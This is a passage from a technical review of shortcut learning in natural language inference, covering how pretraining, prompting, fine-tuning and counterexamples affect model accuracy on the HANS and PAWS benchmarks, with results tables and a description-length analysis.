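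The prompt examples seem to help mainly by showing the model how to answer. With no examples, the model gave the two permitted answer words a combined probability of 70% on average, and two examples raised this to 100%. Examples also correct a preference for one of the answers. Accuracy was 73% when both examples were entailments and 70.2% otherwise. A prompt with no counterexamples was enough to raise accuracy from chance to 73%, which suggests that the model had learned much of the relevant grammar in pretraining.

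Also adjusting the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy to 78.6%. In a separate analysis with 32 examples and adjusted thresholds, the model classified about 75% of the entailments and 76% of the non-entailments correctly, for a $d'$ of 1.4. It made both kinds of error, whereas RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on MNLI errs almost entirely by labeling non-entailments as entailments.

The developers also tried prompts that could include examples from the same template as the test pair. With these prompts, accuracy rose as they added examples, so even a model of this size benefits from seeing the construction it is about to judge. Prompting the model with HANS examples therefore partly teaches it HANS's constructions, though much less than fine-tuning on those examples does.

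### Chat models and newer open models

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested chat models on all three parts of HANS, first with no examples and then with three random MNLI examples in the prompt. These are averages over the three parts, with $d'$ calculated from them:

| Model | Entailment, no examples | Non-entailment, no examples | Entailment, three examples | Non-entailment, three examples | $d'$, none | $d'$, three |
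|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96% | 85% | 94% | 88% | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Gemini-Pro | 83% | 65% | 95% | 53% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65% | 61% | 94% | 24% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 82% | 77% | 63% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | 69% | 43% | 99.8% | 3% | 0.3 | 1.0 |

GPT-4 did well with or without MNLI examples. For the other four models, three MNLI examples raised accuracy on entailments and lowered it on non-entailments, much as few-shot fine-tuning did for BERT. But $d'$ didn't fall for any of them, so the examples seem to have changed how readily the models answered "entailment" rather than how well they could tell entailments from non-entailments. The change in $d'$ is unreliable for Llama-2-Chat-70B because its accuracies with examples are so extreme.

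Prompting a model to reason before it answers can counteract the shift. When the examples in its prompt included written-out reasoning, Llama-2-Chat-70B got 53% of the non-entailments and 75% of the entailments right.

Yuan and colleagues also conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts when they answer directly, but their HANS results don't support this well. Without examples, the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat got 37%, 16% and 43% of the non-entailments right, with no steady trend. With examples, the smallest version did best on these pairs, at 56%, but it accepted only 59% of the entailments, so it did little better than guessing.

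In 2025, *When Does Meaning Backfire?* reported that GPT-4o, given no examples, scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. Adding a formal description of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised HANS accuracy to 87% but lowered MNLI accuracy to 75%. The researchers attribute both changes to GPT-4o predicting non-entailment more often, so the HANS gain is not good evidence that it understood the sentences better.

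Results from GPT-4 and GPT-4o can't isolate the effect of pretraining on unlabelled text. Companies train chat models further on instructions and example answers, which may include MNLI or similar datasets, and OpenAI hasn't published its training examples. GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG provide better evidence of this effect, though they are older and weaker models.

*Lost in Inference* (2024) tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters and three Mistral models, and found that HANS still separates stronger from weaker models. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a HANS accuracy of only 52.3% for Google's small Gemma 3 1B model with a few examples in the prompt. The researchers then multiplied the output of certain attention heads by 1.5. These heads help link a phrase to the place where it belongs in the sentence, as in "the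 book that the judge read". Accuracy rose to 54.9%. The model may therefore process some syntax that it doesn't fully use in inference, but the gain is too small to be strong evidence.

Nobody seems to have published HANS results for the strongest models of 2026. Results on other inference items suggest that recent models can do the task well without fine-tuning. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) found that Qwen3.8-27B and two OLMo 3 models scored about 89% on MNLI without examples, after a correction for any constant preference for one answer. RoBERTa-large scores about the same when fine-tuned on all of MNLI's training pairs. Applying the same correction to HANS results would help show whether a prompted model's errors come from poor understanding or a badly placed threshold.

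### Whether models have seen HANS during pretraining

HANS has been freely available online since 2019, along with its labels and 30,000 similar training pairs, so a model pretrained on web text may have been trained on them. Even ESIM scored almost 100% on HANS after training on such pairs.

Contamination can't explain the early improvements, because BERT is older than HANS and RoBERTa appeared only months after it. Contamination is more likely for GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and later models.

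*Lost in Inference* found almost no effect of contamination on the inference benchmarks it studied, including HANS. The low scores of some recent models also suggest that contamination has little effect. Gao and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B got only 39% of the non-entailments right, so if HANS was in its pretraining data, the model evidently hadn't learned the answers in a form it could use.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran a more detailed check in November 2026 on MNLI and ANLI, not HANS. They searched the public pretraining text of OLMo 2, a close predecessor of OLMo 3, for exact 13-word sequences from the test items. They found 21% of the MNLI premises but only 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses, so the text contains many of MNLI's sources but apparently few complete test pairs. When they damaged the items, for example by deleting every noun, models lost about as much accuracy on items whose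 premise appeared in the text as on the others.

They also wrote 368 inference pairs based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, which none of their eight models could have seen. The models coped with missing words about as well on new pairs written in MNLI's style as on MNLI itself. They should have done much worse on the new pairs if memory explained their robustness on MNLI. On new pairs with no words missing and without MNLI's usual cues, all eight scored between 93% and 98%. Recent models can therefore do inference on unfamiliar sentences, although these pairs don't specifically test full overlap.

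The 13-word search would not work well on HANS because its sentences average only about nine words. A search for shorter runs could find chance matches on the web, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer." An exact search would also miss copies in another format, such as a table or a program.

A better check would be to generate new pairs from the HANS templates with different nouns and verbs. A model that did much worse on these than on the published pairs would probably have memorised some of the test. Equal scores would be harder to interpret, because the model could have learned the templates from the public examples. Ruling that out would require full-overlap pairs built from constructions that HANS doesn't contain.

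## Which sentence types improve and whether the gain carries over to other tests

A model can raise its HANS score by improving on every sentence type or only a few, so the table below compares accuracy on the three parts of HANS. The 2020 figures come from Tu and colleagues, and the 2021 figures come from *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models*, a study of Chinese inference that also tested RoBERTa in English.

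| Part of HANS | BERT-base, 2020 | RoBERTa-base, 2020 | RoBERTa, 2021 | Counterexamples of this type in MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 75.8% | 88.5% | 95.6% | 189 |
| Constituent | 59.1% | 70.0% | 69.2% | 58 |
| Subsequence | 52.7% | 63.9% | 68.1% | 14 |

The last column comes from McCoy and colleagues' nested counts of 261, 72 and 58. Subtracting each count from the one before it gives the number of pairs that match each part.

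All three models do best on the part of HANS with the most counterexamples in MNLI and worst on the part with the fewest. Tu and colleagues also make this connection, noting that 85% of the counterexamples they found are of the lexical-overlap type. But three parts are a very small sample, and they may differ in difficulty for other reasons. The counts also don't explain the size of the gains. RoBERTa-base improved on BERT-base by about 11 points on both the constituent and the subsequence part, although MNLI has four times as many constituent counterexamples. With only 14 subsequence counterexamples, RoBERTa-base probably applied something it had learned from other training pairs or from pretraining.

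The pattern is similar in Chinese. OCNLI, a Chinese dataset of about 50,000 pairs collected in much the same way as MNLI, has 264 counterexamples to the lexical-overlap heuristic and 28 to the subsequence heuristic. On a Chinese version of HANS, a Chinese RoBERTa fine-tuned on OCNLI got at least 64% of the lexical-overlap non-entailments right and at least 52% of the subsequence ones.

Training on more standard inference data didn't help with the harder constituent and subsequence pairs. The same study fine-tuned the English RoBERTa on 1.3 million pairs from four datasets, including MNLI. The model scored 96.8% on lexical overlap, 65.1% on constituent and 67.8% on subsequence pairs, which was no better overall than with MNLI alone.

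### How much a single template can add

Each part of HANS has five non-entailment templates, so a model that masters one more of them gains 20 points on that part's non-entailment pairs, or 10 points on the part as a whole. RoBERTa-base's 11-point gain on subsequence pairs could therefore come almost entirely from one template. Both studies report RoBERTa's accuracy by part, not by template, so their results don't show which templates improved.

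For BERT-base, McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tuning runs do give results by template. These are eight of the ten non-entailment templates in the two harder parts:

| Part | False pair | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsequence | The managers near the scientist shouted. → The scientist shouted. | 12% | 0–35% |
| Subsequence | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. → The senator saw the actor. | 7% | 0–23% |
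| Subsequence | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. → The actors presented the doctors. | 6% | 2–13% |
| Subsequence | The senators paid in the office danced. → The senators paid in the office. | 0% | 0–2% |
| Constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | 41% | 14–70% |
| Constituent | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. → The lawyer saw the banker. | 17% | 2–42% |
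| Constituent | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. → The doctors resigned. | 0% | 0–3% |
| Constituent | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. → The athletes saw the author. | 0% | 0–3% |

BERT-base often labels the clause right after "unless" as not entailed, but it almost never does so for the other clause, although "unless" leaves both uncertain. It seems to have learned something about the words next to "unless" without learning how conditions work.

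Assuming the 2021 RoBERTa got all the entailment pairs right, it got 91% of the lexical-overlap non-entailments right, but only 38% of the constituent ones and 36% of the subsequence ones. A model would score about the same on either of the last two types if it handled two of the five templates perfectly and failed the other three.

Juneja and colleagues compared BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI and found that those more accurate on lexical-overlap non-entailments tended to be more accurate on MNLI too, while those more accurate on constituent non-entailments tended to be less accurate on MNLI. A single overall HANS score therefore combines abilities that can change in opposite directions.

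### Full overlap and nearly full overlap

HANS contains only pairs with full overlap, so it can't show what a model does when a word or two differ. Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned base-size BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on SNLI's human-written pairs, which they grouped by overlap:

| Overlap | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
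| 100% | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80–99% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 60–79% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 40–59% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 20–39% | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| 1–19% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| 0% | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

BERT's accuracy on non-entailments falls by 70 points between the 80–99% overlap group and full overlap. The fall would be gradual if BERT only became more likely to answer "entailment" as overlap increased. Its rule seems to be closer to "answer entailment unless the hypothesis contains a word that the premise doesn't support".

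This rule works well on crowdsourced data because people who write a false hypothesis usually use a word that isn't in the premise, such as "women" where the premise has "men". HANS hypotheses use only words from the premise, so a model that follows the rule labels them all as entailed.

The same rule would explain the errors at the other end of the table, where BERT wrongly rejects 44% of the entailments with 1–19% overlap. None of the three debiasing methods that Rajaee and colleagues tried fixed this. Results from a standard stress test for inference models also fit the rule. The test adds "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses, which introduces new words without changing the correct label. In the Chinese study, RoBERTa scored only 61% on this test, compared with about 87% on sentences with typing errors.

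RoBERTa's gains on HANS may not fully carry over to other tests. Rajaee and colleagues found that RoBERTa was 48% accurate on HANS non-entailments, compared with 29% for BERT. On SNLI non-entailments with full word overlap, RoBERTa was 18% accurate, compared with 13% for BERT.

Labelling errors may make the improvement on SNLI look smaller than it is. Based on Gururangan and colleagues' percentages, SNLI's training set has about 16,000 full-overlap pairs labelled as entailment and only about 700 labelled as non-entailment. If annotators mislabelled 2% of the true entailments as non-entailments, over 300 of those 700 labels would be wrong. Even then, a perfect model would score above 50%, so such errors can't fully explain RoBERTa's 18%.

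### Whether HANS sentences are simply unfamiliar

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested models on HANS and on pairs from the MNLI development set with more than 80% overlap:

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MNLI high overlap, entailment | MNLI high overlap, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
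| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large seems to rely heavily on word overlap judging by HANS, but hardly at all judging by MNLI. Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS non-entailments require knowledge of constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice and adverbs like "probably". A model could fail on these sentences because it hasn't learned how the construction affects the inference, even if it doesn't generally rely on word overlap.

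They argue that such tests can't avoid this problem, because overlap is relevant to entailment. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis lowers the overlap and makes the pair neutral. Overlap is often necessary for entailment without being sufficient. Joshi and colleagues measure sufficiency by how likely a feature $f$ is to produce a label $y$ when added to an example that has neither. In simplified notation, for an example with context $c$, this is

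$$\text{PS}_c = P\big(Y_{+f} = y \mid f \text{ absent and } Y \neq y\big)$$

where $Y$ is the example's actual label and $Y_{+f}$ is the label it would have with the feature added. They call a feature spurious to the extent that this probability, averaged over contexts, falls short of 1. To check whether a model treats overlap as sufficient, a test must keep the overlap high and change the label some other way. This brings in new material, such as a passive, which the model may not understand.

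The comparison between HANS and MNLI is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because all HANS pairs have full overlap and most of the MNLI pairs probably don't. Among the difficult MNLI training pairs that Rajaee and colleagues studied, only about one in eight non-entailments with at least 80% overlap had full overlap. Joshi and colleagues' MNLI accuracies of 82.5% and 93.6% are also close to the 83.0% and 92.7% that Rajaee and colleagues found for SNLI pairs with 80–99% overlap, although the 92.7% comes from RoBERTa-base. Much of the difference might therefore be due to hypotheses containing a word that isn't in the premise.

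Some of the HANS failures are also hard to explain by unfamiliar grammar. BERT-base averages only 19% on subject-object swaps, which use very simple sentences. A model that merely didn't understand a construction might guess or reject the hypothesis, but BERT-base accepts most of these pairs. Word overlap is the obvious explanation for its tendency to answer "entailment" when uncertain.

Similar mistakes occur in ordinary text. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' BERT-base models mislabelled an MNLI pair about a man who leaves one animal behind and borrows another. The hypothesis swaps the animals' names, and 12 of its 13 words appear in the premise.

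The objection affects how we should interpret RoBERTa's gains, because if part of the HANS score measures knowledge of constructions that are rare in MNLI, richer pretraining could raise the score directly, without help from counterexamples. Passives are the most plausible case, since even Min and colleagues' added training pairs barely taught BERT to reject false inferences from them. But this direct effect can't explain why RoBERTa lost most of its advantage when Tu and colleagues deleted high-overlap non-entailments from MNLI, since the deletion didn't change what RoBERTa had learned in pretraining. Unfamiliar constructions therefore make HANS a less exact measure of the overlap heuristic, but they don't rule out either explanation of the improvement.

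RoBERTa's advantage carries over to the MNLI pairs. RoBERTa-large makes 63% fewer errors than BERT-base on the high-overlap non-entailments among them, and 50% fewer on HANS non-entailments. On MNLI as a whole, it makes about 30% fewer in Tu and colleagues' study.

### Much smaller gains on PAWS

PAWS tests the same weakness in paraphrase detection. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built it by taking questions from the Quora dataset, QQP, and using a program to swap words of the same grammatical type. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?" People corrected the results, and five raters judged whether each pair had the same meaning. The test includes only pairs on which at least four agreed.

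Only 28.2% of the 677 test pairs are paraphrases, so a model that relies entirely on overlap scores 28%, not 50% as on HANS. If $A$ is overall accuracy, accuracy on the non-paraphrases is at least

$$\frac{A - 0.282}{0.718}$$

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on MNLI for HANS and on QQP for PAWS:

| Model | HANS non-entailment, at least | PAWS overall | PAWS non-paraphrase, at least |
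|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 0% | 40.6% | 17% |
| BERT-base | 25% | 36.1% | 11% |
| BERT-large | 43% | 40.1% | 17% |
| RoBERTa-base | 48% | 42.6% | 20% |
| RoBERTa-large | 54% | 39.5% | 16% |

(The "at least" columns give the accuracy a model would have if it got every entailment pair or every paraphrase right.)

The minimum rises by 23 points on HANS from BERT-base to RoBERTa-base, but by only 9 on PAWS. BERT-base scores lower on PAWS than the version without pretraining, though that version may just reject more pairs at random. RoBERTa-large's average is also unreliable, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs.

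Bandel and colleagues measured the difficult pairs separately and found a similar contrast:

| Model | HANS lexical-overlap non-entailment, epoch 1 | Epoch 6 | PAWS non-paraphrase, epoch 1 | Epoch 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 9.7% | 76.8% | 9.3% | 21.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 81.4% | 92.4% | 19.0% | 23.9% |
| ELECTRA-base | not tested | not tested | 17.5% | 35.1% |
| ELECTRA-large | not tested | not tested | 23.9% | 42.0% |

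After six epochs, RoBERTa-large's $d'$ is about 4.1 on the HANS pairs but only 0.9 on PAWS, so it barely separates paraphrases from non-paraphrases. ELECTRA, which was pretrained to spot replaced words, does better than RoBERTa on PAWS at both sizes, so the pretraining method may matter more than size here. Even ELECTRA-large, however, gets most of the non-paraphrases wrong.

Tu and colleagues' explanation is that models need more examples to learn the patterns in PAWS, and QQP has fewer of them. They count 247 counterexamples in QQP and 727 in MNLI. PAWS sentences are more than twice as long as those in HANS, and their parse trees are deeper, averaging 11.4 levels compared with 7.5. Within PAWS, both BERT-base and RoBERTa-base become less accurate as sentences get longer and their trees get deeper.

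Other results support this explanation. Zhang and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS from 33% to 85% by adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data, so BERT can learn the task from enough examples. A model that ignored word order didn't learn it from the same pairs. Multi-task training on related datasets also raised RoBERTa-base's accuracy on PAWS, from 42.6% to 51.7%, but didn't improve its accuracy on HANS.

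The proportion of counterexamples is a less likely cause. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the QQP pairs with identical words are not paraphrases, whereas about 10% of MNLI's full-overlap pairs are non-entailments. It is still unclear how much of the difference comes from fewer counterexamples and how much from harder sentences. Testing QQP-fine-tuned models on short, simple question pairs would help separate the two.

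Bandel and colleagues also tested reading comprehension with ALSQA, a set of 365 questions that annotators reworded so that nearly all the content words also appear in the accompanying passage. The passage doesn't answer about half the questions, and the model has to recognise which ones. After one epoch, ELECTRA-base recognised 54% of the unanswerable questions and ELECTRA-large 71%, while both got about 90% of the answerable ones right. Fine-tuning for six epochs instead of one added only about a point for either model. Model size therefore helps on this task too, but longer fine-tuning mostly doesn't. ELECTRA-large was also 7 points better on the ordinary development set, so some of its advantage may come from generally better reading comprehension.

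## How pretraining changes the number of counterexamples needed

Tu and colleagues argue that results on PAWS are weak because harder patterns take more counterexamples to learn. If so, pretraining that makes a pattern easier to learn should reduce the number of counterexamples a model needs, and the effect of adding counterexamples will depend on the pretraining. Experiments on HANS rarely vary both pretraining and the number of counterexamples. The best evidence comes from simpler tasks, where researchers can control exactly how often the training data contradicts a shortcut.

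### RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million to 30 billion words

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained RoBERTa models from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published e-books. They kept three models for each amount and added the released RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining text they estimate at about 30 billion words.

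They then fine-tuned the models to sort sentences into two classes, using training labels that fit both a grammatical rule and a surface rule perfectly. In one task, every sentence in the first class has a main verb ending in "-ing" and has "the" before "a", while sentences in the other class have neither property. The test sentences come from new templates and have only one of the two properties, so the model's answers show which rule it learned. Pairing four grammatical features with five surface features, such as sentence length and capitalised titles, gives 20 tasks.

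A model might use the surface rule only because it can't detect the grammatical feature. To check this, the team also trained each model on tasks where just one rule fits. Most models did almost perfectly, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words handled two grammatical features poorly. The team left out the runs that failed these checks.

Finally, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with sentences that fit only the grammatical rule. These replacements correspond to MNLI's counterexamples.

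| Pretraining text | Contradicting sentences at which the grammatical rule overtakes the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | more than 100, if at all |
| 10 million words | between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million words | between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion words | between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion words (RoBERTa-base) | already partway there with none |

RoBERTa-base was the only model that regularly preferred the grammatical rule without seeing any sentences that contradicted the surface rule, and even it often followed the surface rule. The results also depend on the pair of features. When the choice was between an irregular past-tense verb and capitalisation, RoBERTa-base needed 10 contradicting sentences, and the models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100. When the surface feature was sentence length, most models chose the grammatical rule without any contradicting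 sentences.

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to detect grammatical features early in pretraining but learn to prefer them much later. *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (2021) studied the same 12 models, and its results are consistent with this. Models with less pretraining did as well as the others, or better, on three of six sets of syntax tests, but models with more pretraining generally did better after fine-tuning on other tasks. The distinction between detecting a feature and preferring it is similar to Min and colleagues' missed connection hypothesis, which is that BERT has syntactic information but doesn't use it for inference.

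The models in the table differ in more than the amount of text. The 1-million-word models have 45 million parameters and the rest have about 125 million, and RoBERTa-base was trained for longer and on more kinds of text. There are fewer other differences between the 100-million-word and 1-billion-word models. They are all the same size and use the same text sources, and two of the three at each amount share the same batch size and maximum number of steps. This comparison is close to the experiment that is missing for HANS, and in it more distinct text does seem to reduce the number of contradicting examples needed.

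The thresholds don't carry over to MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 261 counterexamples in MNLI. These make up 0.07% of the dataset, which would be too few for every model in the table except perhaps RoBERTa-base, but 10.8% of the pairs with full overlap, which would be plenty. It isn't clear which figure to compare with the thresholds. Warstadt and colleagues also expect inference to take more pretraining than their tasks, because inference combines syntax with word meaning and knowledge of the world.

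### Measuring how easily a model can extract a feature

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed a more general rule in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. Whether a fine-tuned model uses a feature should depend on how often the training data contradicts the competing shortcut, and on each feature's extractability, meaning how easily the model can extract it from its pretrained representations.

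It can be measured by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the feature from the model's representations, but the probe's accuracy can mislead. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, probed the lowest layer of ELMo, an early pretrained model. Their probe reached 93.7% accuracy on parts of speech and 96.3% on tags they had assigned to words at random, which it could simply memorise.

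Their alternative is to count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. The sender transmits a first small block of labels without compression. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $n$ labels of $K$ kinds, and blocks ending at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total length is

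$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $x$ stands for the representations, $y$ for the labels, and $\theta_i$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. A feature that the probe learns from a few examples gives a short code, because good predictions compress most of the later blocks. By this measure, the parts of speech took 173,000 bits and the random tags 302,000.

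Lovering and colleagues divide the description length of the shortcut by that of the feature they want the model to use, which they call the target:

$$\text{relative extractability} = \frac{\text{MDL}(\text{shortcut})}{\text{MDL}(\text{target})}$$

MDL stands for minimum description length. A value above 1 means the target is easier to extract than the shortcut. Unlike Voita and Titov, they let the whole model adjust while it learned to detect the feature, so their figures measure how quickly the model can learn the feature during fine-tuning.

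### How much evidence a harder feature needs

The team first trained a small recurrent network, without pretraining, on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the target was just as easy (the presence of the number 1), the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network still failed even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

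They then tested pretrained models on 20 small datasets of English sentences. The models had to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the datasets covered subject-verb agreement, words like "any" and "ever" that need a negative context, and sentences with a missing object. Each dataset also had a shortcut, such as a particular word or greater length. For each dataset, they measured how small the share of examples that contradicted the shortcut could be while the model still scored almost perfectly.

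The more extractable the target was relative to the shortcut, the fewer contradicting examples the models needed. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was clearly easier to extract, models learned it even if the training data never contradicted the shortcut.

These correlations compare different tasks within one model, but explaining the HANS results requires comparing different models on one task, so the correlations are limited evidence about HANS. For RoBERTa, the description length of the shortcut alone predicts the evidence needed about as well (−0.73) as the ratio does, while the description length of the target alone hardly predicts it (0.14). On HANS the shortcut is always word overlap, which is presumably easy for every model to detect, so any difference between BERT and RoBERTa would have to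 come mostly from the target.

Some of the team's measurements do compare models, however. The grammatical distinctions took a few hundred bits on average with BERT but about 2,000 with a recurrent network that had only pretrained word vectors. Richer pretraining can therefore make syntax much easier to learn. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown extractability to be a cause. They suggest changing it directly, for instance by training a model on parsing before fine-tuning it on the main task.

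*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models trained with rewards instead of labelled examples. Similarly, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that Hermann and Lampinen found in 2020 that vision networks usually favour whichever of two equally predictive features was easier to decode before training.

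### When a few counterexamples make things worse

Three members of the same team had earlier studied how many counterexamples researchers must add when the target is hard to extract. In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) trained 1,191 recurrent networks on the same kind of number sequences, using 200,000 examples plus up to 100,000 counterexamples of each of two types. One type has the shortcut without the target, as in MNLI's high-overlap non-entailments, and the other has the target without the shortcut, as in an entailment with low overlap.

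The network learned the easiest target even when only one example in 10,000 contradicted the shortcut. It often didn't learn the hardest target even when half of the examples containing the shortcut contradicted it, though it did stop relying on the shortcut.

Adding a small number of counterexamples often hurt accuracy before it helped. Up to about 2,000 counterexamples, or 1% of the training set, accuracy rose on some kinds of example and fell by a matching amount on others. Jha and colleagues explain that a network that uses only the shortcut can't distinguish examples that have both the shortcut and the target from examples that have only the shortcut. If its answer changes for one group, it changes for the other too. The network must be using something else only when accuracy rises on both groups together.

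BERT-base behaves much like this on HANS. Longer fine-tuning and the 405 added inverted sentences both made it reject more true pairs along with the false ones. The parallel is only suggestive, since Jha and colleagues tested no pretrained models. They also kept the original training set at one size, so they can't tell whether the 1% figure reflects the share of counterexamples in the data or their number.

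MNLI is better than their worst cases in one respect: more than 98% of its entailments lack full overlap, so it gives models plenty of evidence that entailment doesn't require it. In those worst cases, the target almost never appeared without the shortcut, and no number of examples with the shortcut but not the target taught the network to recognise the target when the shortcut was absent.

### An illustration in bits

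Description length also gives a rough idea of how much MNLI's counterexamples are worth to a model. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. If stating a rule takes $L$ bits and it then wastes an average of $D$ bits on each of $N$ labels, a syntactic rule replaces the overlap rule when

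$$L_{\text{syntax}} - L_{\text{overlap}} < N\,(D_{\text{overlap}} - D_{\text{syntax}})$$

The left side is the added complexity of the better rule. The right side is what that rule saves, which grows with the amount of data. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, with colour as a shortcut in one setting and hidden watermarks in another. The amount of data at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the amount the theory predicted. They suggest that pretraining reduces the added complexity in advance, but they trained their networks from random weights, so they didn't test this.

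What follows is an illustration of the same idea for MNLI, not a measurement. Take the 2,419 full-overlap pairs, of which 2,158 are entailments and 261 are not. Someone who knows only that overlap is full must treat every pair as having a 10.8% chance of being a counterexample. With entropy measured in bits, the labels then cost

$$2{,}419 \times H_2(0.108) \approx 1{,}190 \text{ bits}$$

Now suppose that a separate rule about negation explains the 133 counterexamples in which only the premise is negated. The other 2,286 pairs include 128 counterexamples, and their labels cost

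$$2{,}286 \times H_2(0.056) \approx 710 \text{ bits}$$

A syntactic rule that classified all the remaining pairs correctly would be worth adopting once pretraining meant it could be encoded in fewer than about 710 bits. If crowdworkers mislabelled 2% of the entailments, even a perfect rule would leave about 310 bits of corrections, lowering that limit to about 400 bits.

Measured in bits, the 405 inverted sentences have a larger effect than their size relative to MNLI (0.1%) suggests. Adding them to the 261 counterexamples raises the penalty for relying on overlap from about 1,190 bits to 2,200, so a rule that previously took too many bits to be worthwhile could become worthwhile. But the shortest rule that removes most of the penalty needn't use grammar. Checking whether the words keep their order would handle every inverted sentence, and BERT's errors after augmentation partly fit such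 a rule.

Separate rules for the three parts of HANS would save at most about 720 bits on lexical-overlap pairs, 320 on constituent pairs and 80 on subsequence pairs.

The calculation ignores pairs with partial overlap, which are far more common and also affect how useful overlap is, and it merges neutral with contradiction. The result also depends on how a program matches words. With Tu and colleagues' count of 727 counterexamples and proportionally more entailments, it would rise from 1,190 bits to about 3,300. The calculation also assumes that a model adopts one rule or another, whereas Marty and colleagues' networks shifted gradually and mixed features near the point where they switched.

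The largest omission is the description length of the syntactic rule, which is unknown for both BERT and RoBERTa. Lovering and colleagues' figures are not a reliable substitute, because they are for single distinctions in artificial sentences and description lengths depend on the data used to measure them. Their figures, a few hundred bits for BERT and 2,000 for the recurrent network, fall on either side of the limit. Taken literally, they would suggest that BERT-base should have little trouble with HANS.

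### How well this explains the HANS results

Among the small BERT models, HANS accuracy stays near 50% while MNLI accuracy climbs by 15 points. The theory predicts a flat stretch followed by a rise if larger models find syntax easier to use, since reducing the difficulty has no effect until it falls below the benefit of using syntax. But this pattern was observed without measuring the difficulty, so the theory can't explain why the rise should begin around BERT-base. It also doesn't predict BERT-mini's nearly random rejections, which look more like the early phase in Jha and colleagues' networks than a choice between two rules.

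The deletion experiment fits the theory better. After Tu and colleagues removed all the full-overlap counterexamples, a syntactic rule fit the remaining full-overlap pairs no better than the overlap rule did, so only a model that found syntax at least as easy to learn as overlap would use it. Most models did fall to about 50%. RoBERTa-large's slight advantage could mean that pretraining had made syntax that easy to learn for a few constructions. Similarly, RoBERTa-base sometimes relied on grammar in Warstadt and colleagues' tasks even when no training sentences contradicted the surface rule. But the theory would also have allowed a large advantage or none, so the small one is only a weak test of it.

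The theory makes a clearer prediction for few-shot fine-tuning. In a sample of 1,536 MNLI pairs, the saving shrinks in proportion, from 1,190 bits to less than five. Any realistic syntactic rule takes more bits than that to describe, so models shouldn't learn one, and the BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on samples of that size did score close to 50% on HANS. The larger OPT models, which scored somewhat above chance after training on 16 pairs, fit the theory only if pretraining had already reduced the bits needed to describe the right inference to almost none. The theory doesn't cover prompted models, because they don't learn new weights from the examples. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that extending extractability to in-context learning isn't straightforward.

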